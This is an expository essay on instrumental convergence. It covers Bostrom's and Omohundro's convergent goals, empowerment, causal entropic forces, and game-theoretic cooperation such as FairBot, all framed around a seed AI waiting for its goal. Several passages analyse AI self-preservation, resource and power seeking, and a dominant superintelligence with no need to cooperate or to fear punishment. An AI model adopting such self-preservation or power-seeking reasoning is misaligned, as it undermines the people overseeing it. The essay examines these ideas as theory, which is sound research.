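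Bostrom's 2012 list was close to Omohundro's. It contained self-preservation, preservation of final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower may or may not resist, and he meant only that agents would have reasons to pursue these things.

His basic argument for cognitive enhancement is that better reasoning tends to improve decisions, and better decisions make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. For similar reasons, agents will tend to want information. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the result an agent can expect with it minus the result the agent can expect without it. This value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

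With the earlier numbers for the drug and the port, the engineers' system can expect 0.6 if it does not know which task is coming. If it learned the task on the first day, it would specialize and could expect 0.9, a gain of 0.3. A system still waiting for its goal may therefore gain more from a hint about its task than from much more intelligence. To get that hint, it would have to ask the engineers or understand them well enough to guess.

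But Bostrom does not think that more intelligence is always worth having. Knowledge that will never affect a decision is worthless to an agent that does not value it for its own sake. Acquiring it takes time and effort, and keeping it takes storage and processing. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent's final goal may also include being ignorant of certain facts.

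His remaining reasons involve other agents. Ignorance can help an agent make commitments and send signals, and other people may have preferences about what the agent knows. For instance, a negotiator cannot reveal her client's highest price if he has not told her what it is. People might also make a deal with a system too simple to deceive them but refuse the same deal with a cleverer one. More intelligence could therefore make an agent a less attractive partner, even if it also made the agent better at finding deals.

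Bostrom claims a "very high" value for cognitive enhancement only when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. This comes much closer than his general argument to saying that enhancement should take priority, but it applies to few agents. A system with a month to prepare for one task of moderate size probably meets neither condition.

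The special case also helps to explain why cooperation is missing from his list. Much of what he writes about technology and resources concerns a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals, which has little need to bargain. He is more tentative about agents that may face others of similar power, writing that strategic considerations complicate their reasons in ways that nobody fully understands and may qualify his examples in important ways.

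### Turning means into ends

In 2008, before Bostrom's paper appeared, two people in the discussions around Yudkowsky's blog were already treating the means common to most agents as ends. One of them, a blogger known as Roko, proposed that we adopt as final goals whatever a supermajority of agents would pursue as means. He called these "universal instrumental values" and thought they were more objective than a list of things humans happen to like. Several readers took them to be Omohundro's drives under another name.

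Richard Hollerith had been working for longer on a similar proposal, "goal system zero", which has two aims. One is to make the process that pursues goals more secure and robust, probably by sending machines from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and by building vast computing power. The other is to refine that process's model of reality, chiefly through physics and cosmology.

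Neither Omohundro's list nor Hollerith's includes cooperation. Hollerith's first aim might require allies, but it might equally require removing anything that could threaten the process. Roko's proposal is more a test than a list. Cooperation would pass if a supermajority of agents would cooperate as a means to their goals, which depends on what those agents are like and whom they deal with.

*Handicapped Superintelligence*, an essay sympathetic to this way of thinking, reports that Hollerith called departures from the most fundamental goal "moral contaminants". It argues that a superintelligence with them would be at a disadvantage if it met aliens that had none. This is a reason to expect certain goals to win a contest, but not to think they are good. The disadvantage may also be small, since an AI that aims to make paperclips but expects a threat from aliens can put off making them until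 it is safe.

These proposals fix the problem that made the Interim Goal System fail, because they give a system something to pursue even if no further goal ever appears. In effect, a system with no goal would behave like one whose goal is pending, but with no set end to its preparation.

### The objections of 2008

Yudkowsky, who had by then abandoned his own early theory, objected that no action is universal, because for any button there is a possible mind with a utility function that favors not pressing it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. But Yudkowsky conceded that, for a given weighting over possible minds, a supermajority would probably press some buttons, such as one that gives out free energy. This is enough for a claim about most agents, but the claim depends on the weighting.

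Yudkowsky thought turning a shared means into an end was a worse mistake. Nearly everyone finds travel useful, so under Roko's rule it would seem worthwhile to drive around with no destination. Suppose a dinner party is worth 5 to you and you have to drive there. The drive is worth 5 only because the dinner is. If you also count driving as an end worth 5, the evening is worth 10, and a drive round the block is worth 5 even though it gets you nowhere. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had missed such cases because he considered only means that humans find appealing, such as creativity.

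If the system had mistakenly adopted intelligence as an end rather than a means, the engineers would notice when they came back with a task. It might prefer to go on studying instead of turning to the fishing dispute.

Yudkowsky also questioned why it should matter what most agents do. An AI that wants paperclips can accept that most agents find travel useful and still see no reason to value travel for itself. Roko's argument will persuade only an agent that already cares about universality. After long thought, Roko agreed that caring about universality was a preference like any other and that a mind could reject it. He had never wanted to put the idea into a seed AI, and said that using brand-new philosophy to write its goals would be far too dangerous.

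One commenter remarked that destroying every agent with different goals also seems useful for almost any goal, and bet that Roko had not considered it. Another replied that this ignores the resources required, and that animals rarely wage war on the rest of their species because they have more productive things to do. This is a fair reply for agents of roughly equal strength, but it is much weaker if one agent can easily disable the others. Cooperation must also be worth the effort, and an agent tends to gain less from an agreement with a rival that is easier to eliminate.

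A critic named Carl raised a different problem in reply to Roko. Suppose that agent X wants as much suffering as possible relative to pleasure, and agent Y wants the opposite. Each wants agents that share its aims to become more capable, but might prefer a world in which all agents were less capable if that served its aims better. X and Y therefore do not agree that greater capability is good.

Roko answered that he had been ambiguous, and had meant that a very large set of agents, "each considered in isolation", would settle on the same means. On this reading he and Carl can both be right. X and Y each want to be smarter, although each would like the other to be stupid. An agent can use intelligence by itself, but an agent considered in isolation has nobody to cooperate with, so Roko's answer supports the claim about intelligence but not the one about cooperation. The value of cooperative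 ability depends on who else is there and what they want. X and Y have exactly opposed aims, so no agreement could benefit both. The two countries in the fishing dispute each want a larger share of the catch, but both want there to be fish next year, so an agreement could benefit both.

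## Models of agents that keep their options open, 1979–2020

Well before anyone proposed a seed AI, economists were studying agents that do not know what they will want in the future. In their model, an agent gathers options first and learns what it wants later, so the model suits an AI whose goal is still pending.

### Preference for flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one thing from it later. Economists call such a set a menu. Suppose you have to book a restaurant today for Friday's dinner. There is a 60% chance that on Friday you will want fish and a 40% chance that you will want steak. Fish is worth 10 to you if you want fish and 2 if you want steak. Steak is worth 10 if you want steak and 3 if you want fish. The restaurants are then worth:

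- fish only: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8
- steak only: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8
- both dishes: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10

In general, the value of a menu *M* is the expected value of its best item under each possible later taste:

V(*M*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*x*, *s*),

where *s* is a taste, *p*(*s*) is its probability, and the maximum runs over the items *x* in *M*. Adding a dish never lowers this value, because you don't have to order it. But a soup worth 1 to you in either mood adds nothing, since you would never choose it.

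Someone who already knows that she wants fish values the restaurant with both dishes at 10, the same as the one with only fish. For her, a combined menu is never better than the better of its two parts. Kreps studied people who can strictly prefer the combined menu to either part, and showed that they choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. This separates the three readings of an unspecified goal. An agent with a pending goal will give up some value for flexibility (up to 3.2 in this example, to have both dishes instead of only fish). An agent with a hidden goal will give up nothing for it, and an agent with no goal is indifferent between all menus.

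A preference for larger menus does not prove that an agent is averaging over its possible tastes. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that such a preference also fits an extreme pessimist, who values each menu by how well it would serve her under the worst taste she might turn out to have. With the numbers above, a pessimist would value the fish restaurant at 2 and the steak restaurant at 3, so she would rank them in the opposite order from the diner who averages. Both diners would still like the restaurant with both dishes best.

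Kreps's formula also leaves out other agents who might react to the menu. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm can send real files or worthless ones, and both send worthless files and get a payoff of 1. If an agreement removes that option from both menus, both get 3. A smaller menu can therefore be worth more when other agents know about it. An agent that simply collects options will miss this and will be bad at cooperation that requires giving options up.

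A month of preparation gives the engineers' system more options when its task arrives. Better reasoning adds options, and so do money and practice at negotiation. A new option matters only if it would be the best one for a task the system is likely to get.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a measure of options that does not depend on the agent's tastes. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they complained that designers had to write a new utility function for every system and task, and they wanted one that would suit any agent. They called their measure *empowerment* and summed up the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Their examples included the board game Othello, in which players try to keep many moves available, and money, which lets its owner choose among many activities.

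Empowerment is the capacity of a communication channel. Normally a channel runs from a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the received signal can carry about the sent one. Here the agent is at both ends. It "sends" a sequence of *n* actions, *A*, and "receives" whatever its sensor reads afterward, *S*. Its empowerment is

E = max I(*A*; *S*),

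where I is the information that the reading carries about the actions, and the maximum runs over every possible way of choosing the actions. If an agent has a hundred actions but its sensor reads the same after each of them, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two readings, its empowerment is one bit.

In a world without randomness, this amounts to counting the states an agent can reach. For example, suppose an agent on an endless square grid senses its own position and, at each step, can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. After *n* steps it can be in any of 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells. One step gives 5 cells and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, two steps give 13 cells and 3.70 bits, and five steps give 61 cells and 5.93 bits.

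Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. If the box cannot move, it blocks some paths, and the agent's five-step empowerment falls as low as 5.86 bits near it. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment near the box rises as high as 7.79 bits, because it can now choose the box's final position as well as its own. But if the agent cannot sense the box, a pushable box makes no difference, and empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere.

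They also suggested that a predator would affect an agent's empowerment, because once the agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect and its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore has reason to avoid predators, even though nobody has given it survival as a goal.

This result resembles Omohundro's drive towards self-protection, but the case for intelligence is less direct. Empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing actions, so it measures what a perfect controller could do with a given body in a given place. Two robots with the same wheels and sensors in the same cell of a maze have the same empowerment, even if one can plan a route and the other only bumps into walls. An introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), also notes that an empowerment-driven agent does not follow the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum.

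Intelligence can still help in at least three ways. A cleverer agent is better at finding the cells where it would have more options. A faster one can take more actions in the same time, and on the grid, going from two steps to five adds more than two bits. Better beliefs also help. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has, and notes that false beliefs make the two differ. An agent that wrongly thinks the box is fixed will expect less control near it and stay away from the place where it has the most. It therefore has reason to explore and learn.

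If the agent can redesign itself, better sensors and actuators raise its empowerment more directly than better reasoning does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggested that empowerment could be used to identify the direction in which evolution or adaptation would change how an organism senses and acts. A seed AI might therefore add cameras, network connections and robot arms before improving its reasoning.

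Empowerment is also a poor substitute for a goal distribution. A corridor with a hundred doors, each leading to an empty room with a different number on the wall, offers log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of empowerment. A corridor with two doors, one leading to a chemistry laboratory and the other to a port's control room, offers 1 bit. A system waiting to hear whether it will design a drug or run a port should choose the second corridor.

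*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures empowerment in bits over a whole period to compare it with log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of possible goals. With four goals that each require a different outcome, log₂ *N* is 2 bits, and an agent with less empowerment than that cannot reliably achieve whichever goal it gets. An agent with 2 bits or more may be able to, but the outcomes it controls may not be the ones its goals require. The later theorems about agents with random goals avoid this problem by defining power as average success over a goal distribution, which makes them closer to Kreps than to Klyubin.

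A further difficulty is that an agent's empowerment shrinks once it starts choosing its actions to serve a particular objective, as *Active Inference* points out. A system that had kept its options open for the sake of a later task would accept this loss, but one whose final goal was empowerment would have a reason not to pursue the task.

### Causal entropic forces

In 2013 a physicist and a mathematician proposed a similar rule in the language of thermodynamics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, imagined a force that pushes a system towards states from which it could follow a greater variety of future paths. They measured this variety by the entropy of all the paths *x* that the system might take over a period τ from its present state *x*₀:

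S(*x*₀, τ) = −*k* ∫ Pr(*x* | *x*₀) ln Pr(*x* | *x*₀) d*x*,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, a conversion factor from physics. If a state leads to two equally likely paths, its entropy is *k* ln 2 ≈ 0.69*k*. If it leads to four, its entropy is *k* ln 4 ≈ 1.39*k*. The force points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest:

F = T ∇S.

T sets the strength of the force and τ sets how far ahead it looks.

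Wissner-Gross and Freer applied this force in four simulations. A particle in a box moved to the center, the point farthest from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it. Wissner-Gross and Freer explained that the cart could easily swing the pole from upright to any other angle. In the third simulation, a disk was stuck inside a tube that was too narrow for a large disk to enter. The large disk knocked a smaller disk into the tube, which freed the stuck one. Wissner-Gross and Freer called this tool use.

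The fourth simulation bears on cooperation. Two disks sat in separate compartments, each next to a handle. A string joined the handles and ran around a bar that held a third disk out of reach. When the force acted on the two disks independently, they lined up and pushed down on their handles together, which brought the third disk within reach of both.

The authors modelled this puzzle on experiments with chimpanzees, rooks and elephants. They chose the masses and the drag so that pulling together moved the third disk with much more force than pulling alone or at different times. They also set the starting positions so that the disks had to time their first push, or one would lose its end of the string. The force explains why the disks acted to free the third one, since freeing it gave the whole system more possible paths, but the authors had designed the puzzle so that joint action was the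 way to free it.

The disks also had no conflicting interests. In the published formula, the variety of paths covers every moving part of the system, not only the part that the force acts on. Both disks were moving towards greater variety in the same system, so neither could gain by cheating the other. They had to coordinate their timing, like two people lifting a sofa. The task did not require them to make a promise, check that the other complied or resist a payoff of 5 for defecting, so the simulation shows little about the ability to cooperate in negotiations and nothing about a disposition to cooperate.

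The paper also does not show that an agent without a goal would seek intelligence. Interesting behaviour appeared only when τ, which set how far ahead the simulation looked, was long enough. For the cart, τ had to be longer than the pole needed to swing through a half circle. The researchers chose τ themselves, and nothing in the simulations let a disk look further ahead. The paper suggested that, in practice, an agent might estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world.

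In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross said that the system "does not require the explicit specification of a goal". But the cart's instruction to increase the variety of its future paths steers it in the same way that a goal would, even though nobody told it to balance the pole. Similarly, the instruction to do whatever was "most correct" would have acted as a goal for Yudkowsky's early AI, which was to have no others.

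*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) extends the idea to groups and justifies it differently, as an argument from maximum ignorance, in which we are as uncertain as possible about which of its available paths an agent will take. The ignorance is the observer's, as it is when an agent's goal is hidden from her. The argument can help her guess what an animal will do next, but it gives the animal no reason to keep its options open.

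The most damaging published criticism is mathematical. Kappen's *Comment* (2013) argued that the force should be zero in the examples given in *Causal Entropic Forces*. When time moves in steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The only randomness in these models is noise, which is the same wherever the system is, so each step adds the same entropy from every starting point. If entropy is the same everywhere, it has no slope and produces no force. Walls that absorbed the particle would change this, but *Causal Entropic Forces* described collisions with the walls as elastic.

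Kappen also considered continuous time, where the path entropy becomes infinite. Measuring entropy relative to a reference process would fix this, but the paper does not specify one. He allowed that his objection might not apply to the two puzzles if some of the moving parts were unobserved, but it would still apply to the particle and the pole. If he is right, something other than the stated formula produced at least the particle and pole results.

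Other criticism was about priority and publicity. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, wrote that he had published the main relations about a decade earlier in a simpler model. The science writer Philip Ball had at first defended the paper against Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis's attack in the *New Yorker*. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) still thought it reasonable for physicists to ask what would happen if particles obeyed an invented law, but he found a video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, "rather over the top". The video claimed that the company's software could earn money trading stocks without being told to, and Ball asked whether the software had made any money or had just done fairly well in a simple simulation.

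An engineer could program a machine to follow this law even though real particles do not. The machine would need a version of the rule that avoids Kappen's objection, and empowerment is one candidate. Empowerment does vary from place to place on the grid with the box, because it measures how much the agent's own actions affect the result, and noise doesn't add to it.

### Agents that share a world

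Cooperation among agents that keep their options open has been studied less than the behaviour of a single such agent. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge, joined at the tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent sensed its own angle and acted to maximize its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one down. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could swing upright together.

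The agents cooperated here more because they were equally strong than because of any preference for cooperation. A strong agent that dominated a weak one generally had more empowerment than either agent had when both were upright, so an agent that could choose its partner's strength as well as its own movements would often prefer a weak partner. This agrees with the suspicion raised by Yudkowsky and Arbital that a much stronger AI would have little use for cooperation.

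Shah and colleagues then changed one agent's rule so that it maximized the *other* agent's empowerment. The agent receiving this help could now get upright in many cases where its own motor was too weak to do so alone. The researchers had to build in this helpfulness because it did not arise from an agent maximizing its own options.

They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn the same way as their neighbours. Without empowerment, the flock settled on a common direction, and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a second flock, 99 agents worked to increase the empowerment of one leader. They lined up with each other, giving up their freedom to choose a direction, and the leader moved against them.

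What the agents sense affects the result. Shah and colleagues report that in Charlesworth and Turner (2019), agents that kept open as many different future *views* as possible did form a cohesive flock moving in one direction. Knowing that agents keep their options open is therefore not enough to predict whether a group will come together or split up, because the result also depends on which options count.

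The simulated agents had no way to negotiate. Each assumed that the others would do nothing when it chose a movement, and treated their actions as noise when it calculated its empowerment. A promise is valuable because it makes another agent's behaviour less noisy, so a model with promises might produce more cooperation among selfish agents, though it might also produce threats.

### Four possible tasks

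To compare intelligence and cooperation directly, we can return to Kreps's method and give the tasks probabilities. Suppose that the engineers will assign their system one of four tasks, each equally likely. It may have to solve a problem alone, carry out a joint project with another organization, win a prize that rivals also want, or do something trivial. It can spend its month on general reasoning, on cooperative ability, or on a special tool that is excellent for the solo problem. Its chances of success (all invented) are:

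| | Solo problem | Joint project | Contested prize | Trivial task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General reasoning** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| **Cooperative ability** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Special tool** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

General reasoning has the highest average result, although it is the best preparation only for the contested prize. An agent that plans for the worst case would also choose it, because its worst result is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for each of the others.

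Now let the joint project have probability *p*, with the rest split evenly among the other three tasks. General reasoning is worth

0.4*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.3*p*,

because its average over the other three tasks is 0.7. Cooperative ability averages about 0.433 over those tasks, so it is worth

0.7*p* + 0.433(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.433 + 0.267*p*.

The two are equal when *p* ≈ 0.47. Above that, the system should spend its month on cooperation. The tool beats general reasoning if the solo problem has a probability above 0.4, with the remaining probability again split evenly.

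Importance has the same effect as probability. If the odds are equal again, but success in the joint project is worth *w* and success in each of the other tasks is worth 1, then general reasoning is worth (2.1 + 0.4*w*)/4 and cooperative ability is worth (1.3 + 0.7*w*)/4. Cooperative ability is therefore worth more when *w* is above about 2.7. A system might reasonably prepare for a treaty negotiation it will probably never conduct, if the outcome matters enough.

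The trivial task doesn't affect the ranking, since the system has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at it however it prepares. But the more probable the trivial task is, the less the ranking matters. If it has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, general reasoning beats the tool by only 0.015 instead of 0.075, and a small difference in the resources they require can reverse the order.

Costs can also change which option is best when the odds are equal. If general reasoning requires rented computers that cost the equivalent of 0.1, its value falls to 0.525 and the tool becomes the best choice, at 0.55. This cost also lowers the threshold above which cooperative ability is the best choice, to a *p* of about 0.32.

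The 0.4 for general reasoning on the joint project is perhaps the most important number in the table. It reflects an assumption that good reasoning helps with cooperation but does not replace practice at it. If general reasoning raised the chance to 0.7, as cooperative ability does, it would be worth 0.7 whatever *p* was. Cooperative ability could then match it only if the joint project were certain, unless cooperative ability took fewer resources to acquire.

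Finally, the system may be able to wait until it learns its task before choosing an investment. If it could then prepare just as well, it would pick the best investment for that task, for an expected value of (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.9)/4 = 0.775. This is 0.15 more than it would expect from committing to general reasoning now. If waiting reduces the expected value by less than 0.15, say because the engineers don't mind a late start, the system should leave the month free and improve nothing until it knows its task.

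## When cooperation is a useful means, 2009–2020

An agent preparing for unknown tasks should put cooperation first only if joint projects are likely or important enough. Several writers have argued that this is true for almost any intelligent agent, because other agents can help or obstruct it whatever its goals are. Others worked out when it is true, and most of the conditions they found concern the agent's surroundings, such as whether it will meet the same partners again and whether those partners are strong enough to matter.

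### Waser's villagers

Omohundro had warned that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would pursue resources as human sociopaths do. Mark Waser, an AI researcher, answered that humans are a counterexample. His *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014) restated his argument that any intelligence with enough foresight will ask for help and consider others, because one that does neither will succeed only briefly before others band together against it.

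An earlier paper, *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Waser, 2009), describes ethical behaviour as an "attractor" for goal-driven systems, meaning a state they tend towards from many starting points, as marbles roll to the bottom of a bowl. Waser blamed human lapses on limited foresight and intelligence. On this view, a thief steals because of a miscalculation that a more intelligent thief would not make. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* argues that a community that wants everyone to achieve their goals should punish members who behave unethically, even if only by withholding help. An agent that wants help and no interference will therefore behave ethically, whatever its other goals.

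But a cleverer thief may also be better at telling which thefts nobody will notice. In 2010, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked what would happen if the AI were too powerful for humans to threaten. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarized a talk in which Fox distinguished axiomatic benevolence, which is part of an agent's basic goals, from instrumental benevolence, which results from other agents' ability to monitor, punish and reward. Humans may have no such ability over a superintelligence.

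Waser replied that many diverse minds solve problems better than a single immense one, so an AI will eventually do better by being sociable even if nobody can threaten it. This argument relies on the usefulness of cooperation rather than on fear, but it also assumes that the AI cannot create the diversity itself by running many different programs. Waser also conceded that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath long enough to be a problem. He therefore wanted to give a seed AI moral emotions that it could not edit, which would be unnecessary if intelligence reliably led to cooperation soon enough.

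His earlier paper proposed extending the definition of intelligence to include the desire to live and work together in an inclusive community. That would make every intelligent system cooperative by definition, but it would not help predict what a skilled planner without that desire would do.

### A seed AI that signs a social contract

In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong told a story about how a seed AI might come to accept rules. A man named Mortimer builds it to make himself happy. Its goals are incomplete, and in some cases it just has to ask Mortimer. As it improves, it questions him until it no longer needs to ask. It then discovers other superhuman AIs, including several that each serve one person, one that represents the population of Liechtenstein and one that the Vatican has built on the Ten Commandments.

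The AIs negotiate a *Nash bargain*, the agreement that maximizes the product of what the parties gain compared with having no agreement. If two AIs are dividing 12 units of computing power and would get nothing without a deal, an equal split gives 6 × 6 = 36, while a split of 7 and 5 gives only 35. In the story, each AI agrees to maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. They publish the parts of their code that deal with ethics so they can trust each other, and they promise to resist any new AI whose ethics they find unacceptable.

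Mortimer's AI accepts all this because trust serves its existing goals. But an AI that honours a contract only while it benefits from doing so is a poor partner. The contributor recognised this, and wrote that the arguments for signing a contract appeal to good consequences, but an agent needs something like duty to keep it afterwards and something like virtue to convince others that it will. A skilled negotiator would therefore have a reason to acquire a cooperative disposition.

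In the story, the AIs increasingly value knowledge, security and control over resources. Each avoids seizing more than its share because it expects the others to resist together. The contributor worried that power might not be balanced enough, in which case the strongest AI would not need to compromise.

A system that is still waiting for its goal would be more impartial than the usual party to such a contract, but harder to bargain with. If the engineers' system will represent one of the two countries in the fishing dispute but does not yet know which, it has good reason to support rules that work well for both. However, the other parties cannot tell what it will want later, and it can calculate its own gains from a bargain only as an average over its possible tasks.

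### Petersen's agent that has to learn its goals

Mortimer's AI had to work out what its goal required. The philosopher Steve Petersen argued that any AI with a complicated goal will have to do something similar, and that this could make it ethical.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, began with the difficulty of specifying a goal. A programmer who tells an AI to maximize paperclips has not said whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world with no paper left to hold. The AI must learn the answers, but learning requires a standard of correctness. If the AI corrects its final goal by some further standard, then that standard was its real final goal. If it has no such standard, it can change its goal but cannot learn a better one. Petersen called this "Hume's dilemma". Yudkowsky's early AI faced the same problem in its search for a goal worth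 pursuing.

Petersen's solution was to use coherence as the standard. The AI adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together as well as possible, and he thought this requirement too formal to count as a goal itself. It rules out a goal that both demands and forbids tiny paperclips, for example, or a goal of making clips from a substance that does not exist. He then argued that coherence would lead the AI to consider other people:

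1. A coherent plan requires cooperation with one's future selves. Petersen borrowed the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will care and try to cancel. To carry out her plan, she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital.
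2. Software can copy itself, swap memories and change its personality, so an AI has no sharp boundary between its future self and a distinct descendant that carries on its goals. It should treat both as successors.
3. An AI that directs its successors towards its own goals will see that its predecessors directed it towards theirs. These predecessors include its human designers, who wanted paperclips that people could use.
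4. The designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's goals either. The AI must therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thought was plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The third step is the weakest. An agent wants its successors to serve its goals because they are its goals. That gives it no reason to serve its designers if they wanted something else. Similarly, a revolutionary government can consistently try to bind future governments while tearing up the treaties of the regime it overthrew.

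The step is more convincing for a system that does not know its goal yet. The engineers' system has no goal of its own that could conflict with theirs, and their intentions are its best evidence about its future task, so it has good reason to learn to understand them. But this only supports paying attention to the engineers, and it involves no bargaining.

Petersen made an exception for goals so simple that an AI would not need to learn them, such as making as many clips as possible of an exactly specified shape and alloy. He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument requires several plausible claims to all be true. For example, five independent claims that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being true.

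### When the partners will meet again

The threat of the villagers' pitchforks can be put into numbers. Take the two firms that exchange data, and suppose that after every exchange there is a probability δ that they will deal with each other again. Each firm sends real files until the other cheats, and from then on sends worthless files forever. A firm that always cooperates can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

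A firm that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later exchange, so it can expect

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating yields at least as much as cheating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the chance of another exchange. This simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With an 80% chance of another exchange, cooperating yields 15 and cheating yields 9. With a 30% chance, cooperating yields about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4.

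Fox's three capacities all affect this threshold. If each firm needs an extra round to notice that the other has cheated, a cheater earns 5 twice, and δ must be at least √0.5 ≈ 0.71. If a cheater can find a substitute partner and still earn 2 a round, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) ≈ 0.67. If a cheater can earn 3 a round without any partner, the threshold is 1. Withholding help, which Waser counted as a punishment, then cannot deter it, because it loses nothing by working alone.

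A high δ makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each firm expects the other to cheat, both do best to cheat, however long the relationship lasts. They therefore need some way to come to expect cooperation from each other. They also need to be unsure when the relationship will end. If both know which exchange is the last, both will cheat in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last exchange then brings no reward, so both will cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first.

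*Morality as Cooperation Part II*, a forum post, connects the repeated game with instrumental convergence. Agents that consistently cooperate get more money, power and computing power over time. These are useful for most objectives, so they would suit a system that does not know its objective yet. But the claim is only that the agents gain *jointly*. A single agent may still gain more by cheating, unless the others can make cheating unprofitable.

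The engineers' system should care more about its reputation if it expects more tasks. If it will design one drug and then be idle, δ is low. If the engineers will keep giving it work that involves the same port and the same two countries, it has reason to be reliable from the start.

### Programs that read each other

Partners who will meet only once need another source of trust. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld note that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theorists have traditionally studied, which creates both opportunities and problems. For example, an AI may be able to show another agent its source code.

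Suppose each firm sends a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. One firm sends a program with the instruction "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." If the other firm sends the same program, both get 3. If it sends any other program, the first firm's program defects and the other firm gets at most 1. Neither firm can gain by changing its program, so they cooperate even though they play only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a *program equilibrium* in 2004.

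The arrangement is fragile because an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. Barasz, LaVictoire and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that base their choice on what the other program will do rather than on how its code is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

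Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though it looks circular for each to require proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of S, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Each FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates. The two programs can have quite different code, as long as both work this way.

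FairBot never gets 0, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 5 by defecting. Another program in the paper, PrudentBot, defects against that program. Roughly, PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

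PrudentBot is very capable of cooperating but has almost no disposition to do so. It cooperates with any partner that requires cooperation in return, but defects against a partner that doesn't. A selfish designer would probably prefer it to FairBot, so agents that can cooperate through their code will not necessarily treat naive partners well.

To find these proofs, programs need enough time and must be able to analyse each other's code. Large neural networks are hard to analyse, and an agent cannot easily verify that a stranger is running the code it has shown. A seed AI that can redesign itself has an advantage because it could rewrite the part of itself that handles agreements in a form that others can check. It could do this without knowing its final goal, since FairBot's commitment covers only its moves in one game.

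### Changing a goal to keep a promise

An AI can also make itself trustworthy by changing its goals. In Bostrom's example, an agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists such changes as an exception to the usual rule that agents preserve their goals.

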